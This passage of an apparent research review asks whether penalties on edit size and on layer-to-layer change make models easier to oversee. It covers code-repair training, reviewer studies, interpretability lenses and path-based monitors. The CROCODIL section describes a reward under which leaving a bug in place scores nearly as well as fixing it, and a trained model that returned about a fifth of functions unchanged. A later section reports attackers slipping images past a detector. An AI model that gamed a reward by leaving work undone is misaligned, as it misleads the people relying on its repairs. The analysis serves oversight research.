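Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *PAFT*, avoid reinforcement learning and train on pairs of broken and fixed programs. They align each pair, mark the tokens that the fix shares with the original, and give those tokens more weight in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,\ell_t}{\sum_t w_t}, \qquad w_t = \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if token } t \text{ can be copied},\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

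Here $\ell_t$ is the negative log-probability that the model assigns to the correct token. Training on this loss teaches the model to copy the input where the reference fix leaves it unchanged. The loss never measures the size of the model's own edits, so it isn't strictly a change penalty.

The extra weight on copying leaves less weight for the fix. In the body of the counting function, 17 of 18 tokens stay the same, so the changed token's share of the loss falls from 1/18 to 1/35. With a copying weight of 4, it would be 1/69. When Yang and colleagues tried that weight, the pass rate on real Java bugs fell from 10.1 to 8.2 percent.

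With the copying weight set to 2, PAFT raised the pass rate of a 6.7-billion-parameter model to 10.1 percent, compared with 6.1 percent for standard fine-tuning. The average edit in successful repairs shrank from 93.5 to 80.7 characters. PAFT also trains on the prompt text and orders the examples from small edits to large ones. With those two changes in place, adding the copying weight raised the pass rate from 8.3 to 10.1 percent, a bit less than half of the total gain, and reduced the average edit from 111.2 to 80.7 characters. Before fine-tuning, asking the model for a minimal change raised its pass rate but didn't make its edits smaller.

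### A reward that can favour doing nothing

Developers often use one model to edit code that another model wrote. Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *CROCODIL*, compared how four open-weight models edited their own code and each other's, along with code from a fifth model. In 14 of 16 pairings, the editor changed its own code less, and seven of these differences were statistically significant. The researchers then trained the heaviest editor, Olmo3 7B, with the reward

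$$R = R_{\text{exec}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\, D_m/D_h}, \qquad D = (c+1)(l+1).$$

Here $c$ and $l$ are the numbers of changed characters and lines, $D_m$ is the model's edit, $D_h$ is the human developer's edit for the same task, and $\alpha = 0.33$. The execution reward $R_{\text{exec}}$ gives 0.2 if the program compiles, up to 0.4 for tests that already passed, and up to 0.4 for tests that the edit should make pass.

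In the counting example, the developer's edit inserts one character on one line, so $D_h = 2 \cdot 2 = 4$. A model that makes the same edit scores $1/1.33 = 0.75$. The rewrite changes about 60 or 70 characters on five lines and scores about 0.03, even though it is correct. If the model returns the function unchanged, the function still compiles and passes its old tests, so the execution reward is 0.6 and the total is about 0.55.

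Leaving the bug in place therefore earns a much higher reward than a correct rewrite and nearly three quarters of the reward for a perfect repair. If a model's attempts either succeed perfectly or fail to compile, about three in four must succeed before attempting a repair earns more on average than leaving the bug. The incentive to leave code unchanged is weaker in many of the real tasks, where changes elsewhere in the project stop the old function from compiling. Even so, the trained model returned about 20 percent of functions unchanged, and it often failed to update a renamed identifier throughout the code when the task required it.

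CROCODIL roughly halved edit size overall. On code by Qwen3.5, the average edit fell from 0.54 to 0.20 on a scale from the smallest edit any model made on a task to the largest. On tasks that the model solved both before and after training, it fell only from 0.31 to 0.22, so part of the larger drop comes from tasks the model failed or didn't attempt. The share of edits that passed all tests rose from 16.9 to 19.1 percent, but it fell from 24.1 to 20.3 percent on code that Olmo3 had written itself.

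### Faults outside the training data

A model could also learn to make small edits by memorizing how to undo particular faults. Zhu and colleagues checked for this by training a 4-billion-parameter model on one set of fault types and testing it on 20 others. Their reinforcement-learning reward was $0.1 - E(M)$ for a passing repair and $-0.2$ for a failed one. Unlike in PRepair, a correct repair with an excess above 0.3 scores worse than a failure. The rewrite of the counting function would get $-0.73$.

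They compared this with fine-tuning on the exact minimal patches, fine-tuning on the model's own smallest passing repairs, and preference training, which teaches the model to prefer its smallest passing repair to its largest. The last column gives the change in score on a general coding benchmark.

| Training | Pass rate, familiar faults (%) | Pass rate, new faults (%) | Excess edit, new faults | General coding (points) |
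|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal patches | 93.2 | 45.8 | −0.008 | −14.9 |
| Own smallest repairs | 78.2 | 78.0 | 0.107 | −6.9 |
| Preference training | 75.2 | 78.7 | 0.092 | −4.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2 | 78.2 | 0.050 | +0.6 |

Fine-tuning on minimal patches gave the smallest edits, but more than half of its repairs to new faults failed. The excess edit is measured only on repairs that pass, so an overseer who looked only at edit size would get a false impression of that model. Reinforcement learning was the only method that kept edits small on new faults without harming general coding. On real Java bugs, it roughly halved the excess edit, from 0.114 to 0.060, while the pass rate barely changed (7.4 to 7.0 percent).

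In the same setup, a reward for correctness alone gave a pass rate of 73.5 percent on new faults, so here the edit penalty helped the model solve the task. The test favours the penalty, though, because every problem was built to have a tiny correct patch.

### Penalizing only unnecessary changes

In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) object that edit size is a poor indicator of whether a repair works. Among attempts by models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, small edit size correlated only weakly with passing the tests (0.13 and 0.14). They argue that optimizing size therefore lowers the pass rate. The weak correlation alone doesn't establish this, since a model could in principle satisfy two unrelated goals at once. Their training results are better evidence. Compared with training for correctness alone, training with PRepair's reward lowered the pass rate by 1.8 points at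 4 billion parameters and 4.6 points at 9 billion, but raised it by 1.0 point at 27 billion. Optimizing size may therefore reduce the pass rate mainly in weaker models.

Their alternative checks what each edit accomplishes. It matches each block of the model's edits with a block of the reference repair, then puts the model's block into an otherwise correct program. If that program passes the tests, the block has repaired its fault. Recall is the share of faults repaired. Precision is roughly the share of edited lines that the repairs needed, with a small allowance for extra lines. The two combine into their harmonic mean, $F_1$, and the reward is

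$$R = \tfrac{2}{3}\,[\text{all tests pass}] + \tfrac{1}{3}\,F_1 .$$

Suppose a program has one fault and the model edits five lines, of which only one was needed. Ignoring the allowance, precision is 0.2 and recall is 1, so $F_1 = 0.33$ and the reward is 0.78. A one-line repair gets 1. A model that correctly repairs one of two faults and touches nothing else fails the tests but still gets 0.22. (Training rescales the two terms separately before adding them, which this example leaves out.)

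| Model size and reward | Pass rate (%) | Precision (%) | Edited lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion, correctness only | 63.9 | 41.7 | 11.9 |
| 9 billion, PRepair's reward | 59.3 | 67.0 | 3.5 |
| 9 billion, PreciseCoder | 62.5 | 67.7 | 3.0 |
| 27 billion, correctness only | 76.3 | 43.2 | 7.9 |
| 27 billion, PRepair's reward | 77.3 | 77.0 | 2.7 |
| 27 billion, PreciseCoder | 79.3 | 79.2 | 2.6 |

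With a 9-billion-parameter model, PreciseCoder recovers most of the lost passes. But it needs a reference repair for every training problem, while PRepair's reward needs only tests. Both favour small edits, but PreciseCoder doesn't penalize a large edit if every line is necessary.

Zhan and colleagues also asked the models to fix 1,512 programs that had no bugs. The 9-billion-parameter model left 37 percent of them unchanged before training and 31 percent after training for correctness alone. It left 47 percent unchanged after training with PRepair's reward and 52 percent with PreciseCoder. The training data contained no correct programs, so the tendency to edit less carried over from repairing broken ones. This helps oversight because a reviewer has nothing to check when a model leaves working code unchanged.

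The smaller edits didn't come from shorter reasoning, since the 9-billion-parameter model's reasoning grew to fill its 4,096-token limit under both PreciseCoder and the correctness-only reward. With PreciseCoder, the share of problems on which the model quoted every faulty line word for word in its reasoning rose from 43 to 71 percent. A reader could therefore more often see which lines the model was considering, although no one tested whether this helps a reader judge the repair.

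### What reviewers prefer

Yang and colleagues asked three annotators, all with doctorates in computer science, to choose the more reasonable patch in pairs of patches for 50 bugs. Both patches in each pair passed the tests. The annotators' choices agreed well with edit distance in characters. They agreed less with the number of changed lines, and little better than chance on pairs where the size measures conflicted. But the annotators had been told to prefer patches that avoid unnecessary modifications, so the study mainly confirms that character distance measures what they had to look for.

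Zhu and colleagues had three developers compare 100 pairs of repairs that all passed their tests and say which repair in each pair was easier to review. In 95 percent of the pairs with a clear majority, the majority chose the repair with the smaller excess edit. This is good evidence that smaller edits feel easier to review, but it doesn't show that reviewers judge them more accurately, because nobody had to find a mistake.

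### Whether reviewers find more defects

Experiments on human code review, which predate these training methods, directly measured how many defects reviewers found. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli added defects to three changes to a text editor and had 50 developers, mostly professionals, review them. Reviewers saw 31 lines for the small change and 233 and 490 for the two large ones. They found a significantly larger share of the defects in the small change. The formal test used only one kind of defect, swapped arguments in a method call, to make the comparison fairer. The result doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the changes also differed in purpose and complexity and everyone reviewed the small one first. The experiment also didn't compare a minimal repair with a rewrite that fixes the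 same bug.

di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, kept the content fixed. They gave 28 developers and students the same change of about 100 lines with three planted defects. Half received it in one piece, and the other half received it as two separate changes, each with its own purpose. The 14 reviewers of the single change found 20 defects in total and the 14 reviewers of the divided change found 17, a difference well within chance. Review time and understanding didn't differ significantly either. False alarms fell from six to one, which was statistically significant, though with so few cases and several outcomes tested, that result needs repeating. The study was also too small to rule out a moderate effect on the number of defects found.

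The results of the two experiments are compatible if reviewers benefit from having less to review overall but not from having the same material split into smaller pieces. That would matter for any penalty on the size of individual steps, since many small steps can add up to a large change.

A smaller diff can also reduce the number of defects that get past a reviewer without improving the reviewer's judgment. Suppose a reviewer catches half of all defects, whatever the size of the diff. If a rewrite introduces four defects and a minimal patch introduces one, the reviewer misses an average of two in the rewrite and 0.5 in the patch, only because the patch has fewer to catch. Better judgment would mean catching a larger share of the defects, or catching the same defect more often in a minimal patch than in a rewrite.

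To test whether smaller edits make faults easier to catch, researchers could show some reviewers a faulty repair alone and others the same repair inside a larger rewrite, giving everyone the same amount of time. They would also need to include correct repairs in both forms, to find out whether reviewers had become more accurate or only more suspicious. Zhan and colleagues warn that precise minimal edits may instead make subtle errors harder to spot. A wrong `>=` in a one-character diff looks much like a correct one, and the diff may omit the surrounding code that a reviewer needs to tell them apart.

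## Whether smaller updates make intermediate states easier to decode

A reviewer can read a draft of a program directly but needs a decoder to read a hidden state. Every language model already has a decoder, its output layer, which turns the final state into a score for each word in the vocabulary. If the last layers change the state only slightly, the state before them is close to the final one, so the output layer should give nearly the same scores for both. This is the most direct argument that a change penalty makes a model easier to read.

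### The logit lens

Let $W$ be the matrix of the output layer, with one row $w_a$ for each word $a$. The final state is the state $x_k$ plus all the updates that follow it, so the model's scores are

$$W\,\text{norm}\Big(x_k + \sum_{j=k}^{K-1} v_j(x_j)\Big).$$

In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist proposed the logit lens, which leaves out the sum and computes $W\,\text{norm}(x_k)$. A change penalty shrinks the terms in that sum.

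Ignoring the normalization, we can say how small the remaining updates have to be. Between state $x_k$ and the end, the gap between the scores of words $a$ and $b$ changes by at most

$$\|w_a - w_b\| \cdot \|x_K - x_k\|.$$

Suppose the two word vectors are 2 apart and ten layers remain, each with an update of length 0.05. The state can move at most 0.5 in total, so the gap changes by at most 1, and a word that leads by more than 1 will still lead at the end. If each update has length 0.5, the limit on the gap's change rises to 10, which guarantees very little.

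The bound depends on the total remaining movement, and many small updates can add up to a large movement. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports cosine similarities above 0.95 between neighbouring late layers of ordinary language models, for example from layer 23 to layer 28. A similarity of 0.95 corresponds to a turn of about 18 degrees. Five such turns in the same direction add up to about 91 degrees, so the states at layers 23 and 28 could be at right angles even if every neighbouring pair points in nearly the same direction.

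### Drifting coordinates and the tuned lens

The logit lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2 but failed on several later models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo 2.7B. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top word was often the last word the model had read.

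The lens is also biased towards some words regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues averaged its predictions over many texts and compared them with the model's own average predictions. In most layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. The average final predictions of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

Part of the trouble is that the remaining updates don't average to zero. If the later layers add roughly the same vector to every state, the output layer is trained on states that include that vector, so it decodes states without it incorrectly. Quemy measured such a shared shift at the last layer of a small Pythia model. A few dimensions also have enormous variance in some layers but not in others. Even without those dimensions, the directions that represent the same information change gradually across layers.

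A change penalty doesn't necessarily prevent this drift. If 30 layers each rotate the coordinates by 3 degrees, a feature that starts along one axis ends up along another, and decoding the early states with the output layer would fail completely. On the angle measure that JREG penalizes, each 3-degree turn scores only 0.0007 and all 30 together score 0.02, compared with 0.5 for a single 90-degree turn. Replacing the single turn with 30 small ones would therefore cut the penalty by 96 percent without changing the total rotation.

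The tuned lens corrects for drift by learning a separate translation for every layer:

$$W\,\text{norm}(A_k x_k + b_k).$$

The vector $b_k$ stands in for the average of the missing updates, and the matrix $A_k$ converts the layer's coordinates into those of the final layer. The model stays frozen while the translations are trained to match its final predictions rather than the correct words, so that training doesn't reward the lens for using information the model lacks. On every model Belrose and colleagues tested, this lens was less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next word better.

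"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" reports a measurement that supports the case for small updates. A translation learned at one layer, which maps that layer's state into the form the final layer uses, usually worked at nearby layers too, with a modest increase in loss. In Pythia 12B, the increase tended to be smaller when the two layers' states had more similar covariance (the rank correlation between loss increase and similarity was −0.78). If a change penalty slowed the drift in states from layer to layer, an overseer might be able to use one decoder for many layers.

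Fitting a tuned lens takes only 250 training steps, or about 66 million tokens, and works on a finished model. An overseer who only wants to decode the next word early therefore has little reason to ask a developer to pretrain a model with a change penalty. To justify that request, the penalty would have to reveal something the tuned lens doesn't.

### The geodesic assumption

Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Tracing Representation Progression*, give the argument from similarity a theoretical basis. They assume that training with weight decay leads a transformer to move its states along a geodesic, the shortest path between two distributions in optimal transport. Each state then lies on a straight line between the first and the last:

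$$x_k = \Big(1-\frac{k}{K}\Big)x_0 + \frac{k}{K}\,x_K .$$

The assumption comes from an earlier proof about residual networks with weight decay. A kinetic-energy penalty favours this path more directly than weight decay does, so the theory describes the ideal case for a change penalty.

On such a path, each state is closer in direction to the final state than the previous state is. If the first and final states have equal length and are at right angles, the cosine similarity with the final state is 0 at the start, 0.32 a quarter of the way through, 0.71 halfway and 0.95 three quarters of the way through.

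Jiang and colleagues then connect similarity to the prediction. They assume that the trained classifier shows neural collapse, a pattern in which the final states of each class nearly coincide, the classes spread as far apart as possible, and each class's row in the output layer points toward that class's states. If a layer raises the score of the correct class by $\delta$, their proof has the score of each other class fall by $\delta/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of classes. The probability of the correct class then rises from

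$$\frac{1}{1+r} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{1}{1+r\,e^{-n\delta/(n-1)}},$$

where $r$ is the ratio of the wrong classes' total weight to the correct class's weight. With ten classes, a starting probability of 0.20 and $\delta = 1$, the new probability is 0.43.

This proof also assumes that successive states have the same length. That doesn't quite fit the geodesic assumption, because a straight line between two states of equal length passes closer to the origin in the middle. A simpler argument works without assuming equal lengths or neural collapse. Along a straight path, a linear classifier's score gap between any two classes changes linearly, so if the final class leads a rival at layer 8 and at the last layer, it must lead at every layer between them. Once the final class ranks first, it therefore stays first, which is the pattern, known as saturation, that Jiang and colleagues wanted to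 explain.

In DeiT-S, a 12-layer image classifier, they found roughly what the theory predicts. Similarity to the last layer and accuracy under the output classifier rose together through the layers, though a few images had negative similarities between distant layers. Language models fit the assumption of a straight path at constant speed less well, given the late jump that Shibata and colleagues measured and the turns of over 40 degrees that Pandey and colleagues measured.

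Under this assumption, the intermediate states are only mixtures of the first and last states, as in the lowest-energy flow, so they contain no steps for an overseer to discover.

### Penalizing dissimilarity and training every layer to classify

Jiang and colleagues tried to increase the similarity in two ways. One was a penalty close to a change penalty, except that it compares each state with the final state and not with its neighbour:

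$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \beta \sum_{k} \lambda_k \big(1 - \cos(x_k, x_K)\big).$$

Adding a similarity term to the loss when training a 12-layer DeiT model on ImageNet barely improved either the similarity or the accuracy of the middle layers. Jiang and colleagues show the comparison as curves for a single penalized model. They suspect that the similarity term and the classification loss were badly balanced, and that making states alike doesn't make them useful for telling classes apart.

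This is weak evidence against change penalties because the penalty hardly raised the similarity, so the experiment didn't test how a large rise would affect decoding. Other cosine penalties have had much larger effects, and the evenly weighted version of JREG cut the total displacement of a small language model by three quarters.

The other method, aligned training, applies the output classifier at every layer and averages the classification losses:

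$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aligned}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{2k}{K(K+1)}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(W x_k, y).$$

With 12 layers, the first layer gets 1.3 percent of the weight in the loss and the last gets 15.4 percent. Equal weights helped the early layers but made the last layer worse. For image models, Jiang and colleagues also alternated this loss with the ordinary last-layer loss at each training step, so the last layer got 58 percent of the weight on average.

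Aligned training substantially raised both similarity and middle-layer accuracy. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary 12-layer model needed all 12 layers to reach its full training accuracy, while the aligned model needed about seven. On ImageNet, the aligned model stopped at the first layer where its prediction was confident enough. It ran 1.36 times as fast and reached 77.96 percent accuracy, compared with 80.28 percent for the ordinary model. A model with a separate classifier for each layer reached 78.32 percent at 1.42 times the speed. Fine-tuning BERT and GPT-2 this way also improved their middle-layer predictions.

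Training the layers to be decodable made their states more similar, but training directly for similarity did little to make them easier to decode. A developer who wants early predictions should probably include them in the loss. An overseer should be careful with these predictions, because aligned training rewards each layer for showing a good guess at the answer but not for showing the evidence behind it.

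### A change penalty tested with probes

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing the readability of intermediate states in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*. They pretrained small language models on children's stories and textbook passages, penalizing the difference between each state and the next. One version of the penalty uses the squared distance and the other uses $1-\cos(x_{k-1}, x_k)$.

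They then trained linear probes on the states of every layer of the 650-million-parameter model. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a hidden state, in this case the answer to a test that asks for the right ending to a short story. The probes did better on the model with the cosine penalty than on the ordinary one.

The penalized model was also better at the task itself, as the table shows. The last column averages ten scores from language-understanding tests.

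| Model | Penalty (weight) | Story endings (%) | Average of ten scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650 million parameters | none | 61.75 | 43.33 |
| | cosine (0.5) | 64.39 | 46.06 |
| 150 million parameters | none | 59.89 | 41.10 |
| | cosine (0.5) | 61.35 | 42.78 |
| | squared distance (0.5) | 57.64 | 41.64 |
| | squared distance (2.0) | 56.52 | 40.64 |

If a model is better at choosing story endings, a probe should be able to extract more about the endings from its states. The probes may therefore have improved because the model did, rather than because its states became easier to decode. The squared-distance penalty made the smaller model worse at choosing endings, so the benefit also depends on the measure of change.

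Even at equal performance, an accurate probe would show that information is present in a state, but not that the model uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress this limitation in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research. The information may be left over from earlier processing. A probe can also succeed by picking up something that merely correlates with the property. One check is to train the same probe on random labels to see how much accuracy it gets from its own flexibility.

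Razzhigaev and colleagues also found that the cosine penalty made the steps between states less linear at every layer. In ordinary models, a linear map predicts each state from the previous one almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99 out of 1, partly because each block adds so little. The result was unexpected because the penalty brought neighbouring states closer together, which would be expected to make the steps more linear. The researchers suggest that the model compensates for smaller updates with more nonlinear processing. If so, a penalty could make each step harder to follow even as it makes each state easier to probe.

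The story-ending probes also don't test whether an overseer could read the intermediate states, and nobody appears to have tested this on a model trained with a change penalty. Razzhigaev and colleagues chose the property in advance and trained the probes on labelled examples. An overseer looking for unexpected behaviour doesn't know which property to look for and has no labelled examples of it.

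### LayerSkip

LayerSkip, a method for making language models faster, is a useful test of whether early decoding requires small updates. During training, it applies the output layer to the middle layers, much as aligned training does, so that the model can stop early on easy words. If early decoding required small updates, a model that predicts words well from its middle layers should not change its state sharply at the end.

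Shibata and colleagues still found the jump at the last layer in a Llama model trained with LayerSkip. LayerSkip didn't remove the jump but may have made it smaller, which they couldn't check because they had no matched model trained without the extra losses.

A state can turn sharply without changing the prediction. For example, in two dimensions and without normalization, let the vector for "cat" be (1, 1) and the vector for "dog" be (−1, 1). The state (1, 0) gives "cat" a score of 1 and "dog" a score of −1. If the last layer moves the state to (1, 2), the scores become 3 and 1. The state has turned by about 63 degrees, but the gap between the scores is still 2, so the probabilities are the same. A change penalty applies even to movement that raises all the scores equally, which has no effect on the prediction.

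A small update can also change which word scores highest, for example if the top two words have scores of 5.00 and 4.99. In the decoder models that Razzhigaev and colleagues examined, including the OPT and BLOOM families, each block adds little to the state and neighbouring states point in nearly the same direction, yet the logit lens fails on OPT 125M and BLOOM. Small updates are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for early decoding with the model's own output layer. The lower middle-layer losses of the JREG models suggest that small updates can still help, but an overseer can't use update size to measure how readable a state is.

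### Legible transformers

Another approach restricts what the parts of a state can mean, without limiting how much the state changes. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, builds a language model whose units act like statements that are true or false of the text. Each feed-forward unit computes two numbers between 0 and 1, $A$ and $B$, and combines them as $A\cdot B$ ("A and B") or $A\cdot(1-B)$ ("A and not B"). The values that attention moves between tokens have the same form.

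A value of 0.5 would be hard to interpret, so training includes a crispness penalty, $v(1-v)$, which is zero when $v$ is 0 or 1 and highest at 0.5. Oskin counts a unit as a readable detector if more than half its values lie within 0.1 of 0 or 1 and its variance across texts is at least 0.003. The variance threshold excludes units that barely respond to their input.

With the crispness penalty alone, only 2 percent of the feed-forward values met this standard. Most had settled at a constant. The reason is an identity for a value with mean $\mu$:

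$$\mathbb{E}[v(1-v)] = \mu(1-\mu) - \operatorname{Var}(v).$$

A detector that is 1 on a tenth of all tokens and 0 on the rest has a variance of 0.09, which equals $\mu(1-\mu)$, so its penalty is zero. A unit that is always 0 also has a penalty of zero and is much easier to learn. Once a unit is always 0, it gets almost no gradient to change it.

To fix this, Oskin added a second penalty on any unit whose variance falls below 0.003. A detector that fires on only 1 percent of tokens has a variance of about 0.0099, so this penalty does not apply to it. A further change let each unit learn how much to behave like an ordinary one. The table reports perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and lower is better.

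| Training | Readable feed-forward values (%) | Readable attention values (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crispness penalty alone | 2 | 20 | 240 |
| With the variance penalty | 25 | 45 | 144 |
| With the learned blend as well | 78 | 50 | 143 |

The final model performed about as well as a conventional transformer of the same size. All the models have 125 million parameters, and each result comes from one training run. The readable share is unstable because many units are just above the variance threshold. Oskin reports that it can change by tens of points between checkpoints.

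Change penalties risk a similar collapse because they are also zero for a useless solution, a network that leaves its input unchanged. In both cases, only the task loss can push the network to do something useful. Oskin could repair the penalty because he could write a definition of a readable unit into the loss, but there is no comparable definition of a readable update.

Even in this model, it is easier to tell when a unit fires than what it contributes. Oskin decoded the vector that each feed-forward unit adds to the state. With the logit lens, 38.7 percent of these vectors decoded to a recognizable category of words. Counting vectors that decoded with either the logit lens or a tuned lens raised the share to 65.3 percent overall, and from 15 to 73 percent in one middle layer.

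The units also work together. Removing any single "A and B" unit had almost no effect on the loss, but removing all of them raised it by 0.65 nats. In the deep layers, abstract features such as the start of a new clause were spread over 15 to 40 units. An overseer could read most of the units correctly and still miss a concept that no single unit carries. Oskin also judges readability by a statistical standard, so these results don't measure how well another person would understand the model.

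### The next word and the procedure behind it

The logit lens and the tuned lens both estimate the model's final output. Barez and colleagues point out that this is different from what the model is computing. The tuned lens may hide the computation, because it is trained to make every state resemble the final prediction. In experiments they cite, it skips over intermediate steps more than the logit lens does.

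In an example on Neuronpedia, an interpretability website, a Qwen model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and it answers correctly without writing out any reasoning. Presumably it first identifies the spider and then recalls that spiders have eight legs. If a lens shows "eight" from layer 20 onward, an overseer can see when the answer became available. To learn how the model reached that answer, the overseer would need to see "spider" in an earlier layer and know that the model used it.

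The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, is better suited to finding such steps. It measures how a small change in the state at one token would alter the final states at that token and all later ones, and averages this effect over many texts:

$$J_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_K^{t'}}{\partial x_k^{t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t .$$

Applying the output layer to $J_k x_k$ gives the words that the state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. A word can therefore appear among them because the model is using the concept that word names, even if it isn't the next word.

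This still isn't a full account of the procedure. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses the lens mathematically and concludes that it reads a small number of concepts the model is likely to express soon. Results also vary between models. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating the core claims about the lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, but *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* found it roughly 100 times worse than the logit lens at ranking the right word on GPT-2, a much older model.

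A change penalty could make the Jacobian lens less informative. If the later layers add little, and what they add barely depends on the state, then $J_k$ is close to the identity matrix and the lens reduces to the logit lens. Something similar already happens near the end of ordinary models. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens is most useful between about 38 and 92 percent of the way through the layers, and after that it mostly shows the output. A penalty that brings earlier states closer to the final one might extend this final stretch and leave fewer layers where "spider" is visible. It might instead make "spider" visible in more layers, if slower change keeps it in the state for longer.

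Researchers could test this by giving two-step questions to pairs of models that differ only in the penalty and answer equally well. For each model, they would count the layers in which an overseer can identify the hidden step without being told the question. If the hidden step is "spider" and the answer is eight, they would then replace the part of the state that represents "spider" with the part that represents "ant" and check whether the answer changes to six. If it doesn't, the overseer has decoded a word that the model wasn't using.

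## Whether slowly changing states are easier to monitor

An overseer can sometimes monitor a computation without decoding its states, by noticing when they change in an unusual way. Eusebi and colleagues, for example, predicted a language model's errors from the path of its states. A change penalty could help this kind of monitoring by making normal paths more alike, so that unusual ones stand out. The most direct test of that idea comes from image classifiers.

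### Detecting adversarial images from their paths

An adversarial image, altered slightly to fool the network, starts close to normal images of its true class and ends among images of another class, so at some block it has to move differently from its neighbours. Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023), in *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*, built a detector on this idea. For each residual block they computed two numbers from the update $v_k$:

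$$\frac{\|v_k\|^2}{d_k} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \cos(v_k, \mathbf{1}),$$

where $d_k$ is the number of entries in the update and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The update (3, 1) gives 5 and 0.89. The update (1, 3) gives the same two numbers, so this is a very coarse description of the path. A ResNeXt-50 yields only 32 numbers per image. A random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees, then learns to tell normal images from attacked ones.

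Karkar and colleagues attacked every test image, trained the detector on nine tenths of the original and attacked images, and tested it on the rest. Half of the images were originals, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. They ran this test on networks trained with and without the least-action penalty on updates. The table shows the results for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. In the last column, the detector was trained only on the simplest attack, which takes one step along the gradient.

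| Attack | Detector trained on this attack, without / with penalty (%) | Detector trained on the one-step attack, without / with penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 97.1 / 98.7 | – |
| Repeated gradient steps | 97.5 / 99.3 | 96.0 / 98.8 |
| Repeated steps of adaptive size | 94.1 / 97.5 | 89.3 / 92.8 |
| AutoAttack, a combination of attacks | 88.9 / 94.1 | 85.1 / 84.2 |
| DeepFool, toward the nearest class boundary | 100.0 / 99.8 | 91.0 / 75.5 |
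| Carlini-Wagner, an optimized alteration | 98.0 / 98.0 | 93.2 / 75.2 |
| HopSkipJump, using only queries | 99.9 / 99.9 | 93.0 / 76.8 |
| Boundary Attack, using only queries | 96.6 / 97.0 | 90.9 / 75.0 |

When the detector was tested on the attack it had trained on, the penalty raised accuracy by 1.5 points on average. The average gain was about 1 point on CIFAR-100, with no gain on TinyImageNet. When the attack was new, the penalty helped only if the attack was closely related to the training attack, and it lowered accuracy by 15 to 18 points on four of the others. Accuracy on the same four also fell by 3 to 20 points on CIFAR-100, but results on TinyImageNet barely changed. Karkar and colleagues think the penalty makes the features vary less on the training attack, so the detector learns a pattern that is too narrow.

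The last column is more relevant because an overseer usually has no examples of the behaviour that matters most. The effect also depends on the monitor. The Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far a network's activations are from those of normal images, improved by 1.5 to 10.6 points on each of the seven new attacks when the network had the penalty. But on the four attacks where the path detector lost most, the path detector on the unpenalized network was still the best choice.

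The theory behind the method is consistent with these mixed results. Karkar and colleagues prove an upper bound on how differently the penalized network moves similar inputs. The bound loosens as inputs get further from the training distribution, which allows unusual inputs to move differently but doesn't guarantee that they will.

The penalty's benefit is clearer in the false alarm rate. For the one-step attack on CIFAR-10, the detector flagged 3.3 percent of normal images without the penalty and 1.5 percent with it. If one image in 1,000 were an attack, the detector would catch about 98 of the 100 attacks among 100,000 images with or without the penalty, but the penalty would reduce the number of false alarms from about 3,300 to 1,500. Even with the penalty, only about 6 percent of the alarms would be real attacks.

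An attacker can also try to fool the detector. An attacker who could see only whether an image had been flagged got 16.5 percent of the previously detected attacks past the detector on the ordinary network and 6.8 percent on the penalized one. A second attacker, who knew which features the detector used, succeeded with 14 percent on the penalized network. Karkar and colleagues adapted this second attack from one that broke an earlier detector in 2017, and they expect a stronger version is possible.

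This is the only system in this section with a change penalty. It mildly supports the idea that a penalty makes abnormal paths easier to spot, provided the abnormality resembles something the monitor has trained on. An alarm also indicates only that the path is unusual, so somebody still has to find out what the network is doing.

### How looped models settle

Looped models are a natural test of slow change because their states often stop changing on their own as the same block runs repeatedly. As far as the papers describe their training, the models below had no change penalty. Their states settle because of the architecture and other features of training.

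Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, measure settling separately for each token. If $h_t^r$ is the state of token $t$ after loop $r$, the relative change is

$$\rho_{r,t} = \frac{\|h_t^r - h_t^{r-1}\|}{\|h_t^{r-1}\|}.$$

A token counts as converged once the change in its state per loop stays below 2 percent of the state's length, so a state of length 50 must change by less than 1 per loop. In a language model with 100 million parameters, trained with five loops on average, 13,707 of 13,709 tokens converged within 32 loops. The median token took seven loops. In a similar model trained with 25 loops on average, the median was 11.

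Some later tokens converged before earlier ones, and the rank correlation between a token's position and its convergence time was only 0.14. So an overseer who reads the whole text after loop 7 will see some tokens before they have converged and others after. Recording each token's convergence time would avoid this.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, instead measure the distance from each state to the state after 128 loops. Of the four models they studied, Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama converted to use loops settled quickly by this measure, but Ouro kept drifting.

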